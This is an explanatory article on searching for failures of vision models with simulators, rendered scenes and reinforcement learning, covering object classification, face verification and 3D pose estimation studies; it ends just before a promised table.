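# Automated search for failures of vision models with simulators and reinforcement learning

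## Vision models, fixed test sets and controllable simulators

A vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs information about what it shows, such as the kind of object in it or the position of a person's arms and legs. Today, nearly all vision models are neural networks. Developers usually test a model on a fixed collection of labelled photographs and report its average result. Automated failure search instead uses a simulator to generate images on request, and a second program, the search agent, learns from the vision model's mistakes which images to request next. The aim is to find ordinary scenes in which the model under test, or examined model, makes serious errors.

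Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University co-authored three of the main studies, each on a different task. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested models that classify everyday objects. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2022) covered faces, and *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) covered the human body.

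### Three tasks and their outputs

In object classification, the model picks one class from a fixed list. Shu and colleagues used ShapeNet, a library of 51,190 three-dimensional objects in 55 classes, such as lamps. For each image, their models output 55 numbers, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The probability assigned to the true class measures how close the model came to being right or wrong.

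Face verification starts from two photographs and asks whether they show the same person. The model doesn't output a name. It converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the distinguishing features of the face, and a simple rule then compares the two lists. *FaceNet* (2015), a well-known early system, measured the squared distance between them and answered "same" whenever the distance stayed under a threshold. Ruiz and colleagues used cosine similarity instead:

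$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This equals 1 when the embeddings $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. One of their networks had a threshold of 0.298, so it treated pairs that scored above this as the same person and pairs below it as different people. A verifier can make two kinds of error, rejecting a genuine pair or accepting two strangers, and raising the threshold makes the first more common and the second less common. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, the best current systems reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs when the threshold is set to accept one pair of strangers in 10,000.

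The third task is to recover a person's pose and body shape in three dimensions from a single image. The vision model does this by estimating the parameters of an existing body model, most often SMPL. SMPL takes 72 numbers for the pose, which are rotations of the joints and of the whole body, and 10 numbers for the shape, and computes from them a surface of 6,890 points. Some newer systems use other body models. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses one that separates the skeleton from the soft tissue around it, but the output is still a pose, a shape and a camera position. Unlike a class label, which can be exactly right, this output is always off by some distance, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

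### How a fixed test set gives a score

To turn outputs into a score, a tester needs a loss: a function $L$ that compares the model's output with the correct answer and returns a number, larger for worse answers. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th test image, $f(x_i)$ for the model's output on it and $y(x_i)$ for the correct answer. The score on a fixed test set of $N$ images is then the average loss,

$$E \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i),\, y(x_i)\big).$$

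The equality is approximate because $E$ is the expected loss over all images that the same source could have supplied, and the $N$ images are only a sample of them.

Suppose a model is tested on five photographs, and the loss on each is one minus the probability the model assigns to the true class. If those probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.10, the losses are 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.90, and the average loss is 0.28. A cruder loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model gets only the fifth photograph wrong, so the average is 0.2, equivalent to an accuracy of 80%. Both losses give every image the same weight, so a single very bad answer in a large test set barely changes either average.

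*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2008) introduced the classic test set for face verification, LFW, which contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) still counts LFW as a key benchmark and describes its test as ten sets of 300 matching and 300 non-matching pairs, scored by average accuracy across the sets. The main network in Ruiz and colleagues' face experiments scored 99.1% on LFW, or about 54 mistakes in 6,000 pairs.

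The usual benchmark for pose is 3D Poses in the Wild (3DPW), which has 60 video sequences with more than 51,000 frames. Von Marcard, Henschel and colleagues published it in 2018 in *Recovering Accurate 3D Human Pose in The Wild*. They filmed seven actors with a hand-held phone during activities such as shopping, riding a bus and playing the guitar, and worked out the true poses by combining the video with readings from motion sensors on the actors' limbs.

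The standard score on 3DPW is the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE. If $p_j$ is the true position of joint $j$ in space, $\hat{p}_j$ the model's estimate and $J$ the number of joints, then

$$\text{MPJPE} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \hat{p}_j - p_j \rVert,$$

in other words the average straight-line distance between where the joints are and where the model puts them, in millimetres. Testers first line up the two skeletons, so that the person's place in the room doesn't count. On 3DPW they use 14 joints, as *InstantHMR* (2026) sets out. If a model places 13 of them 20 mm from their true positions and misses one wrist by 300 mm, the error is (13 × 20 + 300) / 14 = 40 mm.

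PARE, the most robust of the four models that Liu and colleagues examined, had an error of 82.0 mm on 3DPW. Meta's SAM 3D Body has an error of 54.8 mm. *DreamHMR* (Xu, Gong and Liu, 2026) reports 51.9 mm for a system that uses video rather than a single frame. An error of zero is unrealistic because the reference poses contain errors too. When von Marcard and colleagues checked their method for producing these poses against studio motion capture, on a different set of recordings, the average error was 26 mm.

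### From parameters to an image with a known answer

That 26 mm figure shows how hard it is to label a photograph with a pose. Nobody can read the depth of an elbow from a picture by eye, which is why the actors wore sensors. A simulator avoids the problem by starting with the pose and producing the image from it.

Consider one scene from the setup of Shu and colleagues. The tester takes a three-dimensional lamp from ShapeNet; call it $z$. Twelve more numbers, together called $s$, settle everything else about the picture: three angles and a brightness for the sun, the brightness, distance and direction of a nearby light, and the distance, direction and tilt of the camera. The tester might set the nearby light to a brightness of 0.9 on a scale from 0.3 to 1, place it 10 units from the lamp, and put the camera 3 units away and slightly above. Blender, a free 3D graphics program, computes the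 picture that such a camera would record. In symbols, the image is

$$x = g(z, s),$$

where $g$ is the renderer. The examined model receives only $x$, a grid of coloured pixels like any other. But the correct answer was settled before the first pixel existed: it is "lamp", because $z$ is a lamp. The tester can now turn up the light or swing the camera round and get a new test image, again with its label, provided that the settings stay within a range where a person would still recognise the lamp.

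In the other two tasks, the simulator also supplies the correct answer. Ruiz and colleagues generated heads with FLAME, a face model built from 3,800 scans of real heads. They rendered each face once from the front and once from another angle, using the same shape and skin-texture numbers, so both images were certain to show the same person. Liu and colleagues set the pose of an SMPL body, dressed it in one of 40 clothing textures and rendered it with PyTorch3D, a 3D graphics library. They could then compare the model's estimate with the exact pose used to make the picture, with no sensor error to allow for.

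A photograph is evidence about the real world in a way that a rendered lamp is not, but a simulator gives the tester control. The tester can strengthen the light on the same lamp and keep everything else fixed by changing one number.

### Black-box access

Nobody can try every combination of twelve parameters, let alone the dozens that describe a face or a body, so the search agent needs some guide to where the errors are. The obvious guide would be the derivative, which measures how much the error rises when each parameter changes slightly. An algorithm with these derivatives could keep adjusting the parameters to increase the error. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to the parameters is a product of several factors, and two of them cause problems. One is how much the model's output changes when the image changes slightly, and the other is how much the image changes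 when the parameters change slightly.

The first of these requires the examined model's weights. A tester with black-box access doesn't have them and can only submit images and read the outputs, like anyone who tests a commercial product from outside.

A renderer's derivative is useful only if the image changes smoothly with the scene settings, and in most renderers it doesn't. In rasterization, the common method, the program projects the small triangles of an object's surface onto the image, works out which are visible and colours the pixels they cover, as Xu and colleagues describe. The visibility step causes abrupt changes. If a brass lamp moves slightly sideways, nearly every pixel still shows the same surface, but a pixel on the lamp's outline may switch at once from brass to wall, and the derivative has no useful value at such a jump. Some settings, such as which of 150 background photographs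 Liu and colleagues used, have no derivative because they aren't quantities.

Ruiz and colleagues write that simulators are non-differentiable "in general". Liu and colleagues call their simulator non-differentiable without that qualification, which is probably too strong, because specialised renderers such as PyTorch3D can soften object outlines to obtain approximate derivatives, and SMPL itself is a differentiable function. Their better reason for searching without derivatives is that PoseExaminer treats the model it tests as a black box, and a gradient-based search would need derivatives through the model as well as the renderer. All three teams had trained or downloaded the models they examined, so they could have used the weights. They chose to treat the models as black boxes, which lets the same search run on any model and any simulator but requires more queries, since a search without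 derivatives gets less information from each image.

### Reward, policy and the search loop

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward as its only feedback, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Its policy is the probability distribution from which it draws its actions. In a game, a program may have to make hundreds of moves before it receives any reward, and the main difficulty is working out which moves led to it. Failure search is simpler because each action is a complete list of simulator settings, and the reward follows as soon as the vision model being tested has processed the resulting image. Shu and colleagues used the model's loss as the reward, so the program receives a higher reward when the model's answer is worse.

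Suppose the only setting is the light, which can be dim, medium or bright, and the policy starts by giving each a probability of one third. The search agent draws thirty scenes, ten of each kind, and the average losses are 0.1 for dim, 0.2 for medium and 0.6 for bright. The overall average is 0.3. Bright scenes have an above-average loss, so the update raises their probability and lowers the other two, dim the most. After one update the policy might be 27% dim, 29% medium and 44% bright. The next thirty scenes will include more bright ones, and if those keep causing errors, their probability will keep rising. The update, a policy gradient in the three experiments, needs derivatives of the policy, which the tester wrote, but not of the renderer or the examined model.

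With many continuous parameters a table of probabilities would be far too large. Ruiz and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used bell curves instead, and learning moves the centre of the curve towards settings that cause errors. The loop stays the same:

1. The search agent draws a batch of settings from its policy.
2. The simulator renders an image from each, or a pair of images for face verification.
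3. The examined model processes the images and returns its outputs.
4. A scoring function compares each output with the known answer and computes the error.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy so that settings with large errors become more likely, and the loop starts again.

In Ruiz and colleagues' simplest face experiment, the first step draws 30 numbers for each face, 15 for its shape and 15 for its skin texture. The simulator renders a frontal view and a profile, and the network turns them into two embeddings. Since both views show the same person, a low cosine similarity is an error. The search stops as soon as a pair's similarity falls below 0.298, or after 200 rounds. Shu and colleagues ran a separate search of up to 500 steps for each object. Without the loop's fifth step, the search becomes random sampling, which is the baseline for judging whether the learning helps.

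## The parameter space of an image generator, and what counts as a failure in it

The parameter space is the set of all settings the simulator accepts. A search agent can find only the failures that occur on images these settings produce. Some settings produce images so unclear that a person couldn't label them either, which affects what a vision model's error on them means.

An early search by Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, covered just six dimensions, three for an object's rotation and three for its position. They used 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, and mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they drew poses at random, the model labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of images. Tilting an object about 8 degrees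 from a pose that the model had classified correctly was typically enough to cause an error.

To check whether poor graphics could have produced the same result, the team bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic. Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of ordinary views of these models (36 views of each), better than its 77.45% on ImageNet photographs.

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways of changing an object's pose until the model gave a particular wrong answer. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials. A second method, which estimated derivatives by nudging each pose parameter up and down and rendering again, succeeded in 92%. A renderer built to supply derivatives directly succeeded in only 32%, though they don't consider that figure directly comparable. The renderer's derivatives were also very noisy. Nudging requires two extra images per parameter, which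 is manageable with six parameters but takes much more computation in later spaces, which had many more.

### Objects, faces, bodies and prompts

Twelve numbers describe a ShapeNet scene. Shu and colleagues set the sun's three angles at random and let a reinforcement-learning search choose the other nine numbers, each from 100 evenly spaced values. This allows 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, different pictures of each object. Rendering them all at a thousand pictures a second would take about 32 million years.

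The largest face experiment by Ruiz and colleagues had 62 parameters. Thirty set the shape of the face and thirty set its skin texture. The other two turned the head from one full profile to the other and tipped it up or down by as much as 22.5 degrees.

Liu and colleagues had the longest list of parameters, with 86 numbers. Their simulator takes 63 joint angles, 10 values for body shape, an overall rotation of the body, a skin colour, the position and brightness of a light, and the position and angle of an occluder (a patch that hides part of the person). Clothing, backgrounds and the look of the occluder come from fixed lists, so the search can't try anything outside them. The team used lists because generating new options is slow and early tests suggested that these features mattered less. That was roughly right for clothing, but when the team rendered the poses of 3DPW in front of five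 different backgrounds, PARE's error was between 80 and 85 mm on four of them and 120 mm on the fifth, a crowded scene.

They rarely searched all 86 numbers together. When the search could change both the viewpoint and the joints, it quickly pushed the viewpoint to an extreme, and the team learned little about the joints. In the standard setup, they therefore let the whole body rotate by only 3.6 degrees in each direction.

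A text-to-image model is a different kind of generator, since its input is a sentence. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) used one such model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to generate images of dogs under many conditions, and tested whether a classifier still recognised a dog.

| Generator | What the search can change | Where the correct answer comes from | What it cannot express |
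|---|---|---|---|
| Blender, with ShapeNet objects | Nine numbers for lights and camera | The tester chose the object, and its class is on record | Clutter, objects that block the view, wear and damage |
| FLAME faces | 30 shape, 30 skin-texture and 2 head-pose numbers | Both images share the same shape and texture numbers | Hair, glasses, ageing |
| SMPL bodies | 63 joint angles, 10 shape values, rotation, skin colour, light, occluder | The joint positions follow from the parameters | Loose clothing (clothes are a pattern on the skin), finger positions, new backgrounds |
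| Stable Diffusion prompts | Words for viewpoint, colour, place, time of day and weather | The prompt asks for a dog, and a filter removes poor matches | Exact angles and distances, anything outside the chosen words |

Stable Diffusion can draw fur, rain and a city street, none of which are available in the FLAME or SMPL setups. But its images may not match their prompts, so the correct answer isn't certain the way it is with the three renderers.

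### Searching over prompts

Le Coz and colleagues described each scene by five attributes: four kinds of weather, seven places, day or night, eight colours and three viewpoints. That gives 1,344 combinations. They removed the impossible ones, such as sunshine at night or snow inside a house, which left 1,032. They turned each into a prompt with fixed wording, such as a request for a front view of a red dog in the city on a snowy day.

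The model being tested was a standard ImageNet classifier. ImageNet's classes include 119 dog breeds, so the team added up the probabilities of all 119 and used the total as the probability of "dog". This dog detector was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs.

Because Stable Diffusion starts from random noise, one prompt can produce many different pictures. The team collected 50 for each prompt and measured the share that the classifier got right. They kept a picture only if CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, rated its own prompt as the best match among all 1,032. For some prompts they had to generate hundreds of pictures to get 50. Every prompt mentions a dog, so CLIP could reject a picture of a dog in rain that should have been in snow, but it had no prompt describing a picture without a dog.

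Generating all the images took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination. Bayesian optimisation is meant to avoid most of that computation. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the accuracy of every untested combination, tests the one with the most potential to give a lower accuracy than any found yet, and then refits the model. Le Coz and colleagues started from 10 random combinations and used a linear regression, which in effect estimates how many points each word takes off the accuracy.

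Since they had already tested all 1,032 combinations, they could check how quickly each method would have found the worst tenth, which was 103 combinations. Bayesian optimisation found all 103 after about 300 tests according to one of their graphs, but after about 40% of the total, or roughly 410 tests, according to their text. A genetic algorithm, which creates new combinations from the worst ones found so far, came second. Combinatorial testing, an established method that picks a small set of combinations so that every pair or triple of attribute values appears at least once, did little better than random sampling.

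These savings depend on the failures following a simple pattern. A regression that adds up the effect of each word can't predict that a combination will be hard when its individual words are not, and Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss such a combination. They found a similar effect in the generator itself. Nearly all of its pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, and when they changed "raining" to "snowing" the cartoons disappeared.

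A fixed sentence with five gaps also leaves out everything the tester didn't think of. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removes the template. It starts from an ordinary prompt, such as "a photograph of" followed by a class name, then directly adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the text. In one application, it looks for pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible about that class. It can find pictures that nobody would have known how to ask for, but it needs derivatives through both the generator and the classifiers, so it doesn't work on a black box.

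### The definition of a failure

An error becomes a failure under two conditions: it is large enough, and the correct answer is still clear to a person. As before, $z$ is the object, $s$ the settings, $g$ the renderer, $f$ the examined model, $y(z)$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. A setting $s$ is a failure for the object $z$ if

$$s \in S \quad \text{and} \quad L\big(f(g(z,s)),\, y(z)\big) > T.$$

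$T$ is the threshold for the error. $S$ is the set of allowed settings, which Shu and colleagues define by requiring that, for every test object and every setting in $S$, a person would still give the picture the label $y(z)$. If the generator is random, as Stable Diffusion is, a high loss on one picture may be due to chance, so the loss in the formula should be an average over many pictures made with the same setting. Ruiz and colleagues define failure using such an average.

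For a classifier, the failure threshold is easy to choose, because the top answer is either right or wrong. Face verification already has a similarity threshold. For pose estimation, the tester has to pick an error threshold, and Liu and colleagues chose 90 mm. PARE's average error on the everyday scenes of 3DPW was 82.0 mm, so for PARE a failure can be only slightly worse than a normal result. SPIN, another of the four models they tested, averaged 96.9 mm on 3DPW, which is above the threshold. The comparison is rough, because 3DPW has imperfect labels and busy backgrounds, while the standard search uses clean renders on white. Still, readers can tell little about how bad the failures are from a count at 90 mm unless the size of the errors is also reported.

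Le Coz and colleagues took the lowest tenth of the combinations instead of setting a threshold. This suits a comparison of search methods, but it would label 103 combinations as the worst even for a nearly perfect classifier.

Pose estimation has a further difficulty because an arm that points partly towards the camera can look almost the same in a flat picture as one that points equally far away from it. A model that picks the wrong one has a large three-dimensional error, but a person might make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore reward their search agents for errors in the two-dimensional positions of the joints, which anyone can check against the picture. The 90 mm threshold still applies to the three-dimensional error.

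### The examiner's measure and the measure for pixel attacks

The ordinary test score is an average over images. Shu and colleagues replaced it with an average over objects, and for each object they count only the worst setting:

$$E_{\text{examiner}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s_i \in S} L\big(f(g(z_i, s_i)),\, y(z_i)\big).$$

Suppose the test has two objects, a lamp and a piano, and three levels of light. The model's losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on the lamp, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on the piano. The average over all six pictures is 0.30. The examiner's measure takes the highest loss for each object, 0.9 for the lamp and 0.3 for the piano, and averages them to get 0.60. The result always lies between the plain average and the single highest loss, so one object with a very high loss can't determine the whole score.

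With 10¹⁸ settings, nobody can compute the true maximum loss. The examiner searches for it and reports the loss at its last step, which can't exceed the true maximum. The resulting score can therefore overstate the model's worst-case performance on those objects, but not understate it. Shu and colleagues chose the object from each class that the model recognised with the most confidence, rather than sampling at random. This makes it harder to blame a low score on a badly shaped object, but it also means that the average doesn't describe a typical object.

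The formula resembles one from research on adversarial attacks. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, and the model's answer changes completely. For a single photograph $x$, the worst loss that an attacker can cause is

$$\ell(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y(x)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\Delta$ is the set of changes small enough to count. The measure for pixel attacks is the average of $\ell(x)$ over all the photographs in the test.

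Shu and colleagues name two differences between an attacker and an examiner. The attacker changes an image's pixels, while the examiner changes the scene the image shows, and the examiner's changes can be much larger. Moving the camera a quarter of the way round a lamp changes almost every pixel by far more than a pixel attack would allow, but the result is still an ordinary picture of a lamp. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a pixel attack needs a precise pattern of unrelated changes that a real camera would almost certainly never record, whereas it could record a bus that has tipped onto its side.

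The other difference, which Shu and colleagues consider more important, is where the search begins. An attack naturally starts from the unaltered photograph ($\delta = 0$) and usually stays close to it, so it reveals a weakness near one particular image. A scene has no natural setting for the light or the camera, so the examiner has to start with the whole of $S$, and the results show more about where in that space the model is weak. This is partly a difference in habit, since the attack formula doesn't require the attacker to begin at zero. But $\Delta$ is so small that there isn't much else in it to explore.

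A small $\Delta$ also lets an attacker meet the human standard with almost no extra work, because if a person can't see the change, the correct label stays the same. The examiner has no such guarantee, and someone has to choose $S$ so that every picture in it keeps its label. Four awkward cases show how hard that is.

### A bus on its roof, a chair from the edge, a strange face and a missing dog

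The upside-down bus is the easiest of the four cases. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in odd rotations, and asked people to choose between two labels for each picture. With unlimited time, people labelled 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five image classifiers scored 70.1%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both images and text, scored 97.7%. The pictures therefore contained enough information to identify the objects, so a classifier that mislabels such a bus has failed by the definition above.

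The result depends on how long people look. When a picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, people's accuracy on rotated objects dropped towards that of the classifiers. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur, in which the time people needed to recognise an object grew in proportion to its angle from upright. "Clear to a person" should therefore mean clear to a person who has a few seconds to look, since people took 2.0 seconds on average in the untimed test. Choosing between two labels is easier than naming the object unaided, so 98.9% probably overstates people's accuracy a little.

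A folding chair seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin vertical bar, and a person couldn't identify it even by looking longer, because the same image could show a folded ironing board. If two objects from different classes can produce the same image, any classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. Settings that produce such images don't belong in $S$, because an error on them isn't evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

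Images that a person could not label can still be counted as failures. Shu and colleagues let the camera go anywhere from directly above an object to directly below it, and found that barrels and bowls were among the easiest classes to defeat. They attribute this to both looking like plain round shapes from underneath. If so, some of those errors probably break the researchers' own rule that a person must still be able to give the label. Ollikka and colleagues were more careful at the start, leaving out objects without a clear upright position, such as pens, and objects that look the same from all sides, such as balls.

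The same doubt applies to the 3.09% that Alcorn and colleagues reported. Their random positions included objects very close to the camera and objects at least 28 units away, although they had checked the quality of the object models at only 4, 6 and 8 units. They say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but they give no count, and they call the labelling of arbitrary poses "an ill-posed task". Tests on other networks don't settle whether the fault lies with the networks or the pictures. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two more ImageNet classifiers, got 99.9% and 99.4% of a sample of the same pictures wrong, which either a shared weakness or bad pictures could explain. YOLOv3, which was trained on different photographs and also locates objects, got 75.5% wrong. Ollikka and colleagues cite a failure rate of only 14.5% on random rotations for EfficientNet, a later and much stronger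 network. Part of that gap is due to progress in the networks, and part is probably due to the parameter space, since the later test rotated the objects but didn't move them far from the camera.

With faces, the label stays correct, but the face may not be believable. Ruiz and colleagues found that the faces their search produced often had a long nose, a tucked-in jaw, very pale or very dark skin, or a left side that didn't match the right. They report no test of whether people could match two views of such a head. One shape parameter that their search favoured pulls in the jaw, a change that is barely visible from the front but obvious in profile, so some of these pairs might puzzle people too. Even where people would get the answer right, a failure on a face that nobody has is of little practical interest.

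Unlike a renderer, a text-to-image model may draw something that doesn't match the prompt. If the prompt is "a dog" but the picture shows a bush, a classifier that answers "not a dog" is right, and the generator has failed. An automatic score would wrongly count this as a failure of the classifier.

The risk grows when the search can change more than a few words. Augustin and colleagues began with a picture of a waffle iron and adjusted it until a CLIP-based classifier was sure of that label while a conventional classifier wasn't. The adjusted picture showed a waffle. CLIP had made a real mistake, apparently because the class name contains "waffle", but the starting prompt no longer gave the correct label. Augustin and colleagues had to look at the pictures to discover this. They then found similar photographs on the internet, which CLIP also mislabelled.

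### Checking that an object is recognisable at some setting

Inspecting every image by eye is slow, and *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. The dataset contains 2,618 realistic 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes, rendered in Blender with nine parameters: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. Before testing any classifier, Galella and colleagues wanted to know that the models were good enough, as Alcorn and colleagues had with their 30. They therefore reversed the search and looked for settings at which a classifier gives the right answer.

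They used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws six settings from a bell curve, renders them, ranks them by the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, and then moves and reshapes the curve towards the better ones. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds and, if it still has no correct answer, starts again from a new random point, up to ten times in all. (Shu and colleagues had tried the same reversal on a piano, and ended with a view that their model classified correctly with 100% confidence.)

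The search took a median of 7 rounds per object, or about 42 images, with ViT-B/16, the newest of the three classifiers. AlexNet recognised 98.6% of the objects in at least one setting, and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 each recognised 99.5%. All three failed to recognise the same five objects. Most of these were long and thin, such as a bullet train and a chain, and took up very few pixels even at the closest distance allowed. When Galella and colleagues let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five, so the limits of the parameter space had caused its failures.

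This check rules out broken 3D models, but it doesn't establish the human standard in the definition of $S$. The main reason is that it shows an object is recognisable at one setting, while the definition requires this at every setting. The check also uses a classifier rather than a person as the judge, although the team inspected every model by eye too.

The gap affects how to interpret their main result, that camera distance and height were the leading causes of error across 20 classifiers. Galella and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has too few photographs taken from such distances and heights. That is plausible, but an object at distance 8, the farthest allowed, covers only about a sixteenth of the area it covers at distance 2, so some objects may be too small for anyone to recognize. Showing people a few hundred of the pictures, as in the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, would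 distinguish between the two explanations.

### Keeping the search among possible scenes

An error counts as a failure only if the label is clear and the scene could occur. A search rewarded for errors can end up at any setting the simulator allows, and most combinations of 63 joint angles describe a person with broken limbs. A plausibility prior is a model or rule that keeps the search away from such settings.

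The simplest kind is a list of exclusions written by hand. Le Coz and colleagues removed 312 combinations of attributes this way, but kept green and blue dogs.

Another simple rule limits each parameter separately. Ruiz and colleagues kept every face parameter within two standard deviations of the average, a range that covers about 95% of people for any one parameter. The rule is much weaker for sixty parameters together, because it allows a face on which all sixty are more than one standard deviation from the average. If the parameters vary independently and follow bell curves, as models of this type usually assume, the chance that a real person has such a face is about 1 in 10³⁰. Limiting the combined distance from the average face would exclude these cases.

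Liu and colleagues used VPoser as a learned prior for the body. VPoser is a neural network trained on AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. Its encoder compresses the 63 joint angles of a pose into 32 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a pose. Training pushes the 32 numbers towards a bell curve around zero, so values near zero decode to common poses and values far from zero to rarer ones. The search agents choose these numbers instead of the joint angles. This let Liu and colleagues set the difficulty by limiting every number to the same range, which was −2 to 2 in the standard test, −1.5 to 1.5 in an easy version, and −3 to 3 in a hard one.

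The researchers acknowledge that VPoser has drawbacks. Two poses with similar values for VPoser's 32 numbers can be very different in reality, so the edge of a group of failures is hard to trace in that space. As a prior learned from recordings, VPoser also favours the poses in those recordings. If acrobats are rare in AMASS, the search will seldom try an acrobat's pose, and a test designed to avoid the gaps in one dataset will have the gaps in AMASS instead.

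For this reason they use VPoser only to find the first failing pose. When they explore around that pose, they change the joint angles directly and apply two physical rules. Each joint must stay within its limits, so a knee can't bend sideways, and the body must not pass through itself. Testing the second rule means checking whether any two of the roughly 14,000 triangles on the body's surface intersect. Checking every pair would take almost 100 million comparisons for a single pose, so Liu and colleagues used a bounding volume hierarchy, which groups neighbouring triangles into boxes and those boxes into larger boxes. If the box around the left hand doesn't touch the box around the right foot, their triangles can't touch either, and the program skips those comparisons.

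Neither rule accounts for balance, effort or how one joint restricts another. For instance, most people can raise a bent leg much higher than a straight one, but separate limits for the hip and knee allow the same hip angle in both cases.

To measure how much the choice of limits matters, Liu and colleagues estimated from AMASS how far each joint usually moves, then repeated their test of PARE with joint ranges that covered 20%, 50% and 100% of the recorded poses. The average error in the failures they found rose from 114 mm with the narrowest ranges to 131 mm and 139 mm with the wider ones, and to 150 mm when only the physical limits applied. Strange poses made the errors larger, but PARE also failed well inside the range of common movement.

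## How one search learns where a model fails

A search agent needs a rule for choosing its next settings from the errors it has caused so far. Researchers have tried several rules, and each has to beat random sampling. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019), a study of image changes that make a model fail, describes random search as "often a very strong baseline". In several experiments on simulated images, the apparent benefit of learning depends on how many tries the researchers allowed the random baseline.

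### Policy gradient with a bell curve

Ruiz and colleagues used a bell curve with one dimension for each simulator parameter. The search learns the centre of the curve, $\mu$, while the variance $\sigma^2$ stays at 0.05 for every parameter. If $\rho$ is a list of settings drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $R(\rho)$ is the reward, the goal is to find the centre with the highest average reward:

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \pi}\,[R(\rho)].$$

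The search can't differentiate the reward directly, but a rule called REINFORCE gets round this. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\mu J = \int R(\rho)\, \nabla_\mu \pi(\rho)\, d\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \pi}\,[R(\rho)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi(\rho)].$$

The reward is now just a number that multiplies the derivative of $\log \pi$. For a bell curve that derivative is $(\rho - \mu)/\sigma^2$, so a batch of $K$ samples gives the estimate

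$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\rho_k - \mu}{\sigma^2}\,(R_k - \beta), \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Subtracting the baseline leaves the gradient the same on average but makes it less noisy.

For example, a search over a single parameter with a mean of 0 might draw the values 0.3 and −0.2, which earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. With a baseline of 0.4, the first sample contributes (0.3 / 0.05) × 0.2 = 1.2 and the second contributes (−0.2 / 0.05) × (−0.2) = 0.8. Their average is 1.0, so a step size of 0.1 moves the mean from 0 to 0.1. Both samples raise the mean because the update moves it towards the value that scored above the baseline and away from the one that scored below. Without the baseline, the second sample would have contributed −0.8 and pulled the mean towards −0.2, the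 less harmful value.

The paper by Ruiz and colleagues almost certainly contains a sign error. It defines the reward as the negative of the loss and then maximises it, which would lead the search to the faces that the network handles best. But their algorithm stops when the loss passes the failure threshold, and their results show the search reaching high losses. The example above uses the loss itself as the reward because the aim is to find failures.

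The fixed variance keeps the search local. A variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of about 0.22, so nearly all samples lie close to the current centre. The search can therefore move towards a nearby group of errors without sampling a worse group further away. Ruiz and colleagues report that unsuccessful runs usually settle on pairs of faces with low similarity that the network still accepts.

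### What the face experiments measured

Their main network scored 99.1% on LFW and 99% on 100 random simulated identities, but its "accuracy" under the search was 36%.

The team ran the search 100 times, with up to 200 iterations per run, and 36% of the runs ended without finding a failure. The other 64 runs each found a face that the network didn't recognise from the side. This 64% success rate for the search doesn't measure how often the network gets simulated faces wrong.

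The comparison with random sampling is also uneven, because each random identity counts as one try, while each search run had up to 200. If 1% of random pairs fail, the probability that 200 random pairs contain at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, which is higher than the search's 64%. But the 1% is based on a single failing pair, and if the true rate were 0.1%, the probability would be only 18%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the learning helped.

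The larger experiment, with 62 parameters, is more informative. It drew 1,000 random pairs for each of four networks, which combine different designs (ResNet50 with two kinds of added module, and the smaller MobileNet) with two training losses, ArcFace and CosFace. Ruiz and colleagues report accuracies, which the table below converts into failures and success rates.

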